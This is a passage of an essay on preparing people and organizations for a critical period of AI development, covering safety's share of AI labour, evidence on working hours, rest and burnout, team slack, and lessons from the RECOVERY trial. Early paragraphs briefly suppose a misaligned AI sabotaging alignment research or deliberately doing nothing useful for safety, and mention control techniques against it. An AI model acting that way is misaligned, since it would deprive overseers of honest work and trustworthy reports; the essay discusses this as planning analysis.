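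She recorded the interview in October 2025, before joining METR. She thought the plan's most likely failure was that companies would never make the switch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all described AI as part of their future safety work, but none had committed to a figure. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety, or 0.1%.

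Anthropic has since published roughly the kind of figures she asked for. In one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for research carried out by AI. The Reuters reporter Aditya Soni notes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the true shares may be higher, because work that helped safety and capabilities equally was counted as capabilities work. Both figures are far above 0.1%, but they cover a single week and don't show how much safety work would receive in a race in which every competitor is speeding up.

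Cotra saw problems with forcing the switch. A contract between companies to spend half their computing power on safety would probably break antitrust law. A legal requirement would need inspectors who could question team leaders and distinguish safety research from capabilities research, and she thought hardly any regulators had that much technical knowledge. She hoped companies would raise safety's share gradually, since large organizations are bad at sudden changes.

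The AI systems might also fail to cooperate. Some people who consider alignment very hard object that a misaligned AI would sabotage alignment research. Cotra agreed and added that it would have the same reason to sabotage pandemic defences or anything else that made a takeover harder. She was fairly optimistic that control techniques, which aim to get useful work from possibly untrustworthy AI, would be good enough for early systems. Those techniques require people who can recognize bad work.

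### Who belongs in a reserve

If this is roughly right, a reserve should be smaller than its early advocates imagined and made up of different people. Dividing research into tasks that a newcomer can pick up made sense when newcomers were the extra labour, but by late 2026 an organization would give those tasks to AI agents. The preparation still worth doing is to decide which claims need human review, who can review them, and what those reviewers need to see.

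The most useful outside reservists would be people who can find the flaw in a safety case, and people whose public verdict would be taken seriously by those who disagree with them. A dozen of them may be more useful than several hundred competent programmers. They also need current experience of directing AI agents, because their skills would fade, as in any reserve, and the job itself is changing. Claude led hardly any of Anthropic's research in February, so someone who last worked with agents then would have had almost no practice at the kind of supervision that was common by August.

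Authority is harder to hold in reserve than expertise. A reservist with excellent judgment may still have no authority to halt a training run, reallocate computing power or commit a government to a policy. Only people already in senior posts can do these things, unless someone has delegated the authority in advance. This strengthens the case for keeping senior staff fit to make decisions during the critical period, and for settling beforehand which decisions reservists may make.

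Extra researchers would matter again if people couldn't use the AI. Cotra described a case in which AI systems help with further AI research but deliberately do nothing useful for safety, and control techniques fail to change that. Even with a long slowdown, people would have to do the safety work without AI help. A planner who takes this seriously could keep a second, longer list of ordinary researchers, which costs little as long as they stay in their own jobs.

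## Can a researcher's energy be saved for later?

Nobody can replace senior staff at short notice, so one suggestion is that they pace themselves now in order to sprint later. This could mean avoiding exhaustion, so they can still work when the critical period begins, or building up a surplus, so that someone who takes a year gently has more energy afterwards than someone who worked normal hours. The evidence for avoiding exhaustion is fairly good, but the evidence for a surplus is much weaker, and any surplus seems to last for days or weeks.

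### Where extra hours stop helping

Some of the most detailed figures on very long working weeks come from British munitions factories in the First World War, where men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. A government committee sent investigators to find out how these hours affected output. They took their data from wage sheets and other factory records, and the workers didn't know they were being studied. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, reanalysed 122 of their weekly observations from 1916. These covered about 140 women, 56 men and 15 teenage boys who worked between 24 and 72.5 hours a week in one large factory.

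Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced about as much in 56 hours as in 70. For the same total hours, weeks with Sunday work yielded about 10% less, so 70 hours over seven days produced slightly less than 48 hours over six.

These results make it possible to convert long weeks into ordinary hours. If the value of an extra hour falls evenly from full at 49 hours to nothing at 63, the figures are roughly these:

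| Hours worked in a week | Output, in ordinary hours |
|---|---|
| 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 55 | 54 |
| 60 | 56 |
| 65 | 56 |
| 70 | 54 |

On this curve, someone who cuts a 65-hour week to 50 hours gains 15 free hours and loses six hours' worth of output. That is a good trade for most people, whether or not a critical period is coming. The curve also makes a later sprint less attractive. In the break-even calculation for a researcher who rests for a year, going from 40 to 60 hours a week added 20 hours' worth of output. If it adds only 16, an hour in the critical period must be worth about 9 times an hour now, instead of 7.1 times, for the year off to be worthwhile.

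Pencavel cautions that he has few observations and that workers in a war may push through fatigue that would slow them in peacetime. He also notes that those who fell ill dropped out of the figures, so long hours may do more harm than the curve suggests. But he found no clear decline among 43 individual women in two other workshops, most of whom worked 45 hours a week or less. He concluded that the threshold varies with the worker and the job. soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* compares his study with one of Dutch agents whose longest week was 43 hours, and leaves open whether either curve is a general law.

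Fatigue is harder to detect in research than in a shell factory, where a tired worker's lost output shows up in the same week's count. A tired reviewer who approves a flawed safety case hands in a document much like a rested reviewer's, and the harm may appear months later. But a researcher can also switch to easier tasks as she tires, and AI agents can continue her experiments overnight. The 49-hour figure therefore shouldn't be taken as a limit for researchers. It probably still holds that very long weeks add little and that a free day is worth protecting.

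Exhaustion can also outlast the week that caused it. *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) used similar data to examine whether a long week reduces output in the following weeks because workers have too little time to recover. Sleep experiments have found such an effect over a few days. In *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction*, people who slept four hours a night for five nights were still sleepier, more fatigued and less attentive than at the start, even after a night with ten hours in bed. A 2022 review, *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction*, reports that people who haven't fully recovered from one spell of short sleep seem to do disproportionately badly in the next. A researcher who is already worn out when the critical period begins may need more than a free weekend to recover.

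### How long a vacation lasts

If rest could be stored, vacations should leave a lasting benefit. *Do we recover from vacation?* (de Bloom et al., 2009) pooled seven studies and found that vacations improved health and well-being by 0.43 standard deviations, but a drop of 0.38 after the return to work erased nearly all of the gain. Most of the vacations lasted 10 to 14 days, none of the studies was a randomized trial, and some lost many of their participants before the end, according to Scientific American's *Vacation fade-out*. De Bloom's team then followed about 250 Dutch employees by telephone and reported in The Psychologist that well-being was back at its old level within the first week of work, however long the vacation had been.

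In *We Continue to Recover Through Vacation!*, Speth, Wendsche and Wegge (2023) reviewed 13 studies with 1,428 people and vacations of 4 to 23 days. They found a smaller benefit (0.25) and, after the first week back, no significant difference from before the vacation. They also found that longer vacations did not help more, so they recommend short ones spread over the year.

*I Need a Vacation* (Grant, Buchanan and Shockley, 2025) gives the most favourable estimate. It draws on 32 studies and finds a large benefit that fades more slowly than other reviews found. According to *Holiday benefits last longer than we thought* (Reynolds, 2025), well-being was still higher 21 days after people returned than before they left, and Grant and colleagues estimate that the effect could last up to 43 days. Longer vacations gave a bigger boost, which then faded faster. The reviews disagree about how many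 weeks the benefit lasts, but resting this year for a sprint next year would require a benefit that lasts many months. The reviews also measured how people felt, and people who feel better do not necessarily produce more.

Even if the benefit of rest lasts six weeks, the break-even threshold is much higher than in the earlier calculation, which assumed six months and gave a threshold of 0.6 for four weeks of leave. With a six-week benefit, and assuming a 60-hour week adds 16 ordinary hours, the threshold rises to about 3.4, and the leave must end just as the critical period begins. Someone who has to guess the date within a two-year window has about a 3% chance of getting both the period and the timing right, which raises the threshold to nearly 60.

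### Sabbaticals

A sabbatical is closer to what a senior researcher might do, because it lasts months and usually includes some work. *Sabbatical Leave* (Davidson, Eden and colleagues, 2010) compared 129 academics on sabbatical from ten universities in Israel, New Zealand and the United States, each with a colleague of the same rank, seniority, sex and department who was not on leave. Both groups filled in questionnaires shortly before the sabbatical, halfway through it, and in the middle of the first semester back.

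| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout, on sabbatical | 2.36 | 1.28 | 2.17 |
| Burnout, colleagues | 2.30 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Stress, on sabbatical | 2.78 | 1.90 | 2.60 |
| Stress, colleagues | 2.75 | 2.76 | 2.82 |

During the sabbatical, stress fell by about 1.4 standard deviations and burnout by about 0.8, far more than in most vacation studies. By the middle of the semester after the academics returned, burnout was no longer significantly different from its level before the sabbatical, and stress was still about 0.3 standard deviations lower. People who had cut themselves off from their regular work kept more of the benefit. The team had first approached 819 academics due to go on sabbatical. Fewer than one in six completed the study, and they may not be typical.

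A sabbatical may still have lasting benefits. For *Faculty Learning and Professional Growth in the Sabbatical Leave*, Gardner (2021) interviewed 12 academics at one American university, who described what they learned and the professional relationships they sought out in order to learn it. She notes that researchers have rarely examined what sabbaticals achieve. Knowledge and contacts last longer than the feeling of being rested. A senior researcher who wants a sabbatical to help in a critical period would therefore do better to spend it learning to direct AI agents, or getting to know people in government, than simply resting.

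### Sleeping ahead

The best evidence for storing anything comes from sleep. *Banking Sleep* (Rupp, Wesensten and colleagues, 2009) randomly assigned 24 healthy adults to spend either ten hours or their usual seven in bed each night for a week, then limited everyone to three hours a night for another week. *The Role of Sleep Banking in Reducing Cognitive and Motor Impairments* (Juginović and Rodman, 2026) reports that by the end of the second week, the group that had slept more beforehand had about 6 lapses on an attention test, against about 12 in the other group. In another experiment, 14 men stayed awake for 38 hours on two occasions, once after six nights with almost ten hours in bed and once after six nights with about eight. The extra sleep halved their lapses, from about 16 to 8, and they still reacted faster after a night of recovery. It did not make people feel less sleepy in either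 experiment.

The benefit seems to be limited to simple attention. Rabat, Arnal and colleagues (2019), in *Limited Benefit of Sleep Extension on Cognitive Deficits During Total Sleep Deprivation*, also tested the 14 men on working memory and on holding back a response, and extra sleep did not protect their performance on these tests. Comparing several pieces of evidence in a safety case depends heavily on working memory.

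The extra sleep may also have made up for earlier lost sleep instead of creating a surplus, since many people sleep too little in ordinary weeks. The title of the army version of the paper by Rupp's team, *Paying Down the Sleep Debt*, suggests this. *Pro* (Balkin and Rupp, 2025) argued for a true surplus in a debate in the journal *Sleep*, so the question is still open. The answer hardly matters for planning, because a well-slept person does better either way. Juginović and Rodman found only seven experimental trials, with about 140 mostly young and healthy participants, and several of the trials involved no sleep loss afterwards. Nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. Extra sleep is also hard to get at home, where people who spent almost an hour longer in bed slept only about 20 minutes more. A team with a week's warning of a call-up should probably sleep more that week, but sleeping more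 this winter will hardly help next autumn.

### Borrowing from the future

In 2022 Anna Salamon, who had worked on AI risk for more than a decade, wrote about people who had put parts of their lives on hold because they considered AI an emergency. Her essay, *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, treats emergency effort as a loan from the future. A person can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, exercise and leisure, running up debts or calling in favours. Whether this makes sense depends partly on the time available. Someone with five hours left may be right to skip a night's sleep, but someone with a year left should usually sleep as normal.

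Whether overwork is worth it also depends on how well people know what to do. Someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly what the extra hours are for, so a spell of dull overwork may be worth it. Salamon argued that people trying to reduce AI risk mostly lack such a clear plan, so general abilities such as curiosity, scientific knowledge and practice at working in groups are more likely to help than whatever they could get by giving those abilities up. She based her advice more on this than on any forecast. She would not have been very surprised if the greatest danger had come within a couple of years, or after more than thirty.

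An emergency can also act as a wake-up call, which Salamon expected to produce nearly the opposite behaviour. Someone who has really taken in the danger may drop habits and obligations that serve no purpose, face up to a conflict, or attempt research that could fail. These changes tend to build long-term capacity. To tell the two responses apart, she suggested looking at whether the person exercises, keeps a home that suits them and still takes an interest in new things, or lives on stimulants and says they have no time to read a textbook.

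Her own experience influenced this view. In 2009 she told herself that she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, since after that she would be a negligible part of the effort. Around 2016 she wanted a child but put it off because she thought time was short and her work mattered. She consulted people who knew her well, and the decision seemed sound for a few years. Later she fell into what she called a "bleached out depression", in which it was hard to care about anything. This is one person's account, but it describes a kind of harm that a plan based on working hours would leave out.

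Salamon thought burnout was more common in the field than it should be, but there is little data to check this against. In one survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, 59% reported burnout, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and self-selected, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to answer. The survey also combined several fields and had no comparison group from other industries. It shows some people in these fields are exhausted, but a planner can't use 59% as the burnout rate for AI safety researchers.

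### The case for going all out

A commenter on Salamon's essay defended a high rate of burnout. They thought a fair number of people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. Such a person might do the most good by trying 60 hours, even at the risk of having to leave the field permanently. This is especially likely if work now is worth much more than work later, for example because many more people will soon join.

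The munitions curve gives a rough idea of how long someone has to sustain long hours for the extra output to make up for a later collapse. Someone who works 60 hours a week produces as much in about 33 weeks as a colleague who works 35 hours a week produces in a year. To match five years of that colleague's output, she would have to last more than three years. But few people have to choose between 35 and 60 hours, and she would need 47 weeks to match a year's output from a colleague who works 50. These comparisons also count every week equally, so they understate the harm of collapsing in week 33 if the last months matter most.

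Salamon agreed that if safety depended on one engineering project, and each person's work on it mattered for only a year or two, people who worked 60 hours a week would probably produce more. But she didn't think the world was like that. She expected more than two years, and thought new staff could become more useful with time. In her view, projects were also held back partly by a shortage of managers, and the work needed people who would notice when it was going wrong. Another commenter doubted that insight depends much on hours worked and cited the mathematician June Huh as an extreme example.

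Her condition about time is closer to being met in late 2026, when some forecasters see a substantial chance that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Her condition about the work is probably further from being met than it was, because AI agents now do much of the engineering, the work best suited to long hours. The commenter's argument therefore applies best to a junior person who would otherwise not be in the field. It is much weaker for a senior researcher, who already has a job and whose judgment is hard to replace.

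Another reader worried that essays like Salamon's push too far the other way, and thought many people could ask more of themselves without breaking and might even be happier for it. The evidence on hours doesn't contradict this for someone who now works 35 or 40 hours a week.

### Trying less hard

Elias Schmied's *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026) gives a reason besides burnout to avoid maximum effort. Schmied starts from the possibility that work on AI safety does harm. Regulation can be badly designed, activism can turn people against a cause, and people concerned about safety helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have sped up AI. People in the field therefore have to keep checking whether their work is helping. But the harder they push toward a goal, the more they interpret evidence in its favour, and the less time they have to question it. Schmied concludes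 that, all else being equal, they should try less hard.

Schmied does not say by how much, and he allows that other arguments may outweigh this one. The weakest step is the claim that effort distorts judgment. He calls it well known in psychology but cites no experiment, and the size of the effect matters a great deal. One commenter noted that careful reflection also takes effort, so the advice may really be to push less hard in a direction chosen beforehand. Another suggested that a group can reach sound conclusions even if its members are biased, as a court does when it hears two committed sides. Schmied answered that businesses learn from the market when they are wrong, but nobody gets such feedback about their effect on the long-term future.

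If Schmied is right, someone who rests for a year and then works as hard as she can would be most prone to motivated reasoning during the sprint, just when she has to decide whether a training run should continue. Long hours may still suit people with well-defined tasks, such as repairing a known security flaw. The people who make the final decisions should probably keep a normal schedule throughout, even if those around them do not. Repeated sprints after false alarms would make this more important.

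### What a person can keep in reserve

The benefits of rest fade within weeks, but other things that help a person work hard at short notice last much longer, most obviously good health. Regular sleep, exercise and prompt medical treatment take a few hours a week and are worthwhile even if no critical period comes.

Unused leave is partly a store of time. A professor with five unused weeks may be able to use them for emergency work before her university agrees to a longer absence. Someone already in the field could take a week off in the middle of a long critical period. But saving all of one's leave would defeat the purpose, because it means skipping the breaks that prevent exhaustion. Saving two or three weeks and taking the rest as short vacations is a reasonable compromise.

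For many people, family arrangements determine whether they can come at all. A researcher with young children can agree in advance with a partner, relative or paid carer on who would take over for the first month and what that person would get in return. This is very different from postponing children or a relationship until the danger is over, which Salamon warned against and which may mean waiting many years.

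Standing commitments are easier to change. A senior researcher who sits on three boards, teaches a course and has promised two book chapters can't clear her calendar in a week, but she can let some of these roles lapse as their terms end and accept new ones only if she can leave them at short notice. She would lose some influence and income, but she wouldn't have to be idle.

The most useful preparation may be a deputy who can take over routine duties such as hiring, budgets and staff reviews. If these duties take up 15 hours of a 45-hour week, handing them over frees as much time for critical work as extending the week to 60 hours would, without any loss of sleep. The deputy needs practice as well as a job description, and the senior person's vacation is a good time to get it. *Research Shows That Organizations Benefit When Employees Take Sabbaticals* (Burkus, 2024) describes extended leave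 partly as a stress test for the organization. Two weeks without contact will show which decisions still depend on the absent person, and she can hand those over before her next absence. The organization needs enough slack to spare a deputy.

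## How can an organization be built to absorb more people and work at short notice?

Rested staff and capable deputies are of little use if the organization has no spare capacity. A safety team whose workload suddenly triples needs people with time to take on the extra work. If its staff also triples, it needs a way of dividing the work that newcomers can follow. The organization has to pay for spare time every week, but the team can plan how to divide the work in advance and then only has to keep the plan up to date.

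### Why a fully busy team cannot surge

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why a team with no spare time falls behind so badly. In its simplest standard model, jobs arrive at random, vary at random in length, and go to one person who handles them in order. If u is the share of that person's time in use, the average wait before a job starts is:

wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × average length of a job

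If a reviewer is busy a fraction u of the time, an average of u ÷ (1 − u) jobs are waiting or in progress, and a new job has to wait for all of them. The average wait is the length of 1 job when the reviewer is busy 50% of the time, 4 jobs at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. If a safety review takes two working days, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time starts a new one after an average of eight working days. At 95%, the average wait is 38 working days, or nearly eight weeks.

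If 20% more reviews arrived, the first reviewer would be busy 96% of the time. The average wait would eventually climb to 24 job-lengths, though a surge of a week or two would do much less harm. The second reviewer would have to work 114% of her time, so her backlog would grow for as long as the surge lasted.

A large team needs less slack than a single person if its members can do each other's jobs. When ten interchangeable reviewers share one queue, the average wait is about 0.2 job-lengths if they are busy 80% of the time and 1.7 if they are busy 95% of the time. Ten specialists who can't stand in for one another have ten separate queues, and the average waits rise to 4 and 19 job-lengths. Teaching people each other's work therefore gives some of the same protection as hiring.

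### Is slack waste?

Managers have some reason to distrust this argument, since anyone can call idle time a reserve. According to Nohria and Gulati (1997), opponents of slack argue that it weakens the incentive to innovate and encourages wasteful spending on research. Defenders reply that it lets people try projects that might lead to something important.

Slack may help or hurt an organization, depending on how much it has. *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1996) examined 264 departments of two multinational corporations and found that those with a moderate amount of slack innovated most. Too little slack discourages experiments with uncertain results, and too much leads to lax control over projects.

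The data came from a survey of only two companies, and innovation is not the same as coping with an emergency. *Organizational slack: is more or less better?* reports the opposite pattern in 529 Taiwanese high-tech companies from 1997 to 2005. The link between slack and performance was U-shaped, so a moderate amount of slack could be the worst choice. That study measured the performance of whole companies, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but neither supports a general rule such as keeping 20% of staff time free.

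Filling people's spare time with work that can wait answers most of the objection about waste. In the same queueing model, if urgent jobs interrupt everything else, their wait depends only on how much time urgent jobs take. A reviewer who spends 50% of her time on urgent reviews and 45% on long reports is busy 95% of the time, but an urgent review waits one job-length instead of 19. Cotra's employer had this kind of slack when she put her reports aside to make emergency grants. This only works if managers let the reports run late.

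### Evaluators in 2026

Outside evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities, would be among the busiest people in a critical period, and many were already stretched in July 2026. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to avoid upsetting them.

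Good tests were also becoming more expensive. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, one that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's head, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

Computing costs also rise because models can now attempt longer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) each task used. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. Success on software tasks rose by about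 25% when the token budget increased from one million to ten million. A tester with a small budget may therefore conclude that a model lacks an ability when it has only run out of tokens.

The problem persisted in late November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure. More staff would solve only part of this, because if twice as many testers share a capped connection, each gets half as much use of it. An evaluator's spare capacity therefore has to include computing power and agreed access as well as people's time.

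### Why adding people can slow a project

In the 1960s Fred Brooks managed an operating system project at IBM. When it fell behind, he added programmers, which delayed it further. His 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* turned this experience into Brooks's law: adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification but thought it captured the general rule.

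Adding people can slow a team down. Newcomers produce little at first, and the people who train them have less time for their own work. Communication also becomes harder because there are more pairs of people to keep informed. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so tripling a team from 10 people to 30 increases the number of pairs almost tenfold, from 45 to 435.

As a rough calculation, suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that keeping up with each colleague. Ten people then have 355 hours a week left for the work itself, and 30 people have 765, so tripling the staff only slightly more than doubles the time available for it. With 60 people, the total falls to 630 hours.

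Training newcomers lowers a team's output at first. If 20 newcomers each need eight hours a week of an experienced colleague's time for a month, and produce nothing in that time, the team's output drops from 355 hours a week to 195. After that month, the larger team produces 410 hours a week more than the original team did, but it needs about a week and a half to make up the loss. If the emergency ends within five weeks, the team would have done better without the newcomers.

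Brooks's law stops applying when work splits into independent parts and newcomers can follow written procedures. Among thirty people, there are 435 pairs who may need to coordinate. Splitting them into six groups of five reduces this to 75, with 60 pairs within the groups and 15 between the group leaders. Written procedures also spare experienced staff from explaining the same thing to each newcomer. Some work can't be split this way. For example, someone has to understand a whole safety case to judge whether it holds together.

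### A project that did scale

The UK's RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments on patients in hospital with Covid-19, absorbed the work of thousands of people within weeks. Its leaders, Peter Horby and Martin Landray of the University of Oxford, wanted to be ready before hospitals filled up. The investigators began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020, submitted it for approval on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022, *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*).

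In April more than 400 patients joined on some days. By 8 June, 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals had joined, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. Of these, 6,425 took part in the comparison of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, with usual care. The investigators announced the result on 16 June, less than three months after the first patient joined. The death counts in *Dexamethasone in Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19* show a large benefit for patients on ventilators and a smaller one for those on oxygen:

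| Breathing support at the start | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 95 of 324 (29%) | 283 of 683 (41%) |
| Oxygen only | 298 of 1,279 (23%) | 682 of 2,604 (26%) |
| None | 89 of 501 (18%) | 145 of 1,034 (14%) |

Among patients who needed no oxygen, the drug did not help, and the higher death rate among those who took it may be due to chance. A small trial could easily have missed the three-point difference in the oxygen group. The RECOVERY trial's *Development Safety Update Report* (2026) lists five treatments that reduced deaths in some Covid patients and thirteen evaluations that found no conclusive benefit or harm. Knowing which drugs to stop using was also valuable.

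Most of what made this possible existed before March 2020. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces the design largely to ISIS-2, a 1980s heart attack trial that minimized extra work for hospitals. The health service already had a research network with staff in hospitals across the country, which *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* (Hanney, Straus and Holmes, 2022) credits to large investments over many years. Oxford had two trials units that normally studied other patients. According to Oxford Population Health, one led on computer systems, the other supplied trial managers and expertise in using health records, and both contributed statisticians. Three software developers built the first version of the main systems in 72 hours, a job that would normally take months.

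The organizers also made the work simple. The main outcome was whether a patient died within 28 days, the patient information sheet had two pages, and enrolling a patient took about five minutes after consent. In *RECOVERY trial*, Landray describes a one-page follow-up form and expects ward doctors, research nurses and medical students to do much of the work. Much of the other data came from existing health records.

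RECOVERY got its staff partly by taking them off other work. On 16 March the government told staff with public research funding to put national Covid studies first, and the research network paused the setup of most other studies, according to *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK*. The country's chief medical officers also asked hospitals to give unproven Covid treatments as part of a trial where possible, according to *The RECOVERY trial platform* (Glasziou and Tikkinen, 2021). An AI safety project could not count on such instructions. Even with this help, the Oxford team running RECOVERY worked around the clock at first, and one member called that pace unsustainable.

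One successful trial doesn't prove that this kind of preparation usually works, but some trials without it have gone badly. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, a steroid trial started two to three weeks after the peak and enrolled 26 of the 438 patients it needed. Hanney and colleagues write that many Covid studies in other countries were too small or too poorly designed to be useful.

### Projects kept dormant

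The UK had also prepared specific studies. In 2012 its National Institute for Health Research funded nine pandemic influenza projects, which teams set up and then left dormant. Simpson, Thomas and colleagues (2020) report in *The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* that eight of them were used for Covid. One was ASAP, a trial of dexamethasone for influenza, which became the dexamethasone arm of RECOVERY. The ninth was not used because it depended on a household survey run by others, who had cancelled its fieldwork because of social distancing.

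*Conducting a randomised trial during an influenza pandemic* (Brittain, Meakin and colleagues, 2015) reports that ASAP had approvals for 40 hospital sites and a target of four weeks from activation to first patient. RECOVERY had no finished protocol but took only ten days. This is probably partly because ASAP needed specially packed drugs and placebos, while RECOVERY tested existing drugs without a placebo, which suggests that simplifying the task can save more time than preparing paperwork in advance.

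ASAP's organizers rehearsed its activation in 2015 with a junior doctor as the patient. *Improving readiness for recruitment through simulated trial activation* (Lim, Meakin and colleagues, 2017) puts the cost at £1,995, nearly all of it staff time. The organizers enrolled the "patient" on day 30, two days after the drug packs had arrived. The person who had to approve the packs had been away, and nobody was covering for them. The organizers also found wrong contact details, outdated documents and a stock system that could have disrupted the random order of treatments. They later appointed two deputies for the chief investigator.

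Dormant projects also need protection from ordinary administration. In *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019), researchers describe hospital administrators who regularly tried to close the dormant studies because nothing was happening in them. One study depended on a records system that fewer and fewer doctors used, so its team had to add a second system. Several teams automated their analysis so that substitutes could run it. A dormant AI project would go out of date much faster, since models and testing tools change within months.

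One way to prevent this is to keep a small version running. An influenza study in the same group operated at 5 to 20 medical practices every winter. RECOVERY now tests treatments for influenza and other pneumonia, which keeps its hospitals and staff in practice.

### A checklist for a safety project

RECOVERY and the dormant studies suggest six things to prepare before a call-up:

| What to prepare | How RECOVERY did it | What a safety project needs |
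|---|---|---|
| Written protocol | One main outcome, death within 28 days | A precise question, fixed tests, and a statement of which results would count as failure |
| Data and compute access | Links to existing health records | Signed access terms, reserved computing power and a usage cap that suits the larger team |
| Legal entity | The University of Oxford as sponsor | A body that can hire people, sign confidentiality agreements and accept liability |
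| Onboarding material | Simple rules for ward staff | A short course and a practice task with a known answer |
| Spare managers | Trial managers from an existing unit | One leader for every four or five newcomers, and a deputy for each |
| Tasks cut into pieces | About five minutes to enrol a patient | Tasks that one person can finish and another can check |

Planners can easily overlook the legal entity. The University of Oxford protected the members of RECOVERY's independent monitoring committee against legal action over their work, and reviewers of an AI company's safety claims might want the same protection before they publish an unfavorable verdict. The company could also supply many of the other items, but it should not be the only sponsor of a project that checks its claims.

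A rehearsal is the best test of whether these items are in place. The organizers should start it without warning, give two or three outsiders the written material, and time how long the outsiders take to produce a usable result. The organizers should also have a key person sit out that day.

### Ten times the staff for a disputed evaluation

METR's best-known measurement would suit such a project. It estimates the length of software task that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

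Suppose a team of four normally runs this kind of evaluation, and a government needs an independent replication within a month, so the team grows to 40 people. If they all worked as a single group, there would be 780 pairs of people who might need to coordinate. Dividing them into eight groups of five reduces this to 108 pairs, with 80 within the groups and 28 between the group leaders. The original team can lead only four of these groups, so it must train at least four more leaders beforehand.

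Five of the groups, or 25 people, could repeat the tasks to measure how long people take. Extra programmers are useful here because the dispute is about human speed, which AI agents can't measure by doing the tasks in their place. If five people attempt each of 100 tasks, and a task takes six hours on average, the work takes 3,000 hours. At 30 hours a week each, 25 people finish in four weeks. The original four would need 25 weeks even if they did nothing else.

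Two more groups would read records of the AI model's attempts, looking for scoring errors and cheating. Two people should judge each record independently, much as RECOVERY's monitoring committee had two statisticians run the same analysis and compare results. The last group would run the model and analyse the data. It should withhold early results from both the company and the critics, so that neither side can press for a halt when the results look bad for it.

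A shortage of computing power could easily delay all this work. If 10 of the tasks would each take a person a week, and the model attempts each one ten times, those 100 attempts would use hundreds of billions of tokens. At a cap of one billion a day, they would take most of a year or longer. The team needs a higher cap agreed in writing before the call-up, because adding people can't make up for a shortage of computing power.

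Even a well-run replication would not settle the whole dispute. Collecting ten times as many timings would reduce random error only to about a third of its current size, and would not reduce bias if the new people came from METR's own circle. The organizers should therefore recruit programmers from other backgrounds while there is still time to choose.

Better timings would also do little to narrow the range of 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made its upper limit difficult to find. Finding it requires harder tasks, and writing good ones takes experience that newcomers lack. An evaluation team could write them during quiet months and keep them unpublished.

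## Can part-time and dormant experts be kept ready?

A project designed to absorb fifty newcomers still needs fifty people who will come when asked and know enough to be useful. The fullest plan for keeping such people on call is the Active Long-termist Emergency Response Team (ALERT), which Kulveit and Leech proposed in April 2022. ALERT closed before calling anyone up. Its successor, Sentinel, has a thriving forecasting team, but its reserve is mostly inactive.

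### Lessons from Epidemic Forecasting

ALERT grew out of Epidemic Forecasting, a project that Kulveit started early in the Covid-19 pandemic after spending about two weeks trying to persuade better-placed people to do it. He recruited colleagues from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and friends from the Czech effective altruism community, as he recounts in *What we tried*. The team asked skilled forecasters to estimate unknown quantities, such as the true number of infections, and fed the estimates into an epidemic model. Their website then showed what would probably happen in most countries under no, mild or strong restrictions.

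Governments soon wanted more help than the team could give. It chose to advise several state-level governments in Pakistan and join a modelling group run by Africa's public health agency, but turned away the health ministry of a country with more than 100 million people. Project managers remained scarce. In the middle of the crisis, the organizers were still advertising for one who could work full-time for three months, and they extended the deadline to 10 June, according to *Lead an ambitious COVID-19 forecasting project*.

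The team could not use the funding it was offered. By June 2020 it believed it could forecast the second wave about three months ahead. According to Kulveit and Leech's *How we failed* (2022), a large funder agreed to pay, but the University of Oxford could not accept the money in a way that let the team hire forecasters in time. The team then tried to take the money through a charity, but the funder could not give to a charity it had not vetted, and it considered $100,000 too small a grant to justify the vetting.

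Most of the core members already knew each other, and the founders thought the project would have failed otherwise. But the members had never trained together, and the founders believed that practice beforehand would have settled differences over management style, communication and commitment.

### The ALERT plan

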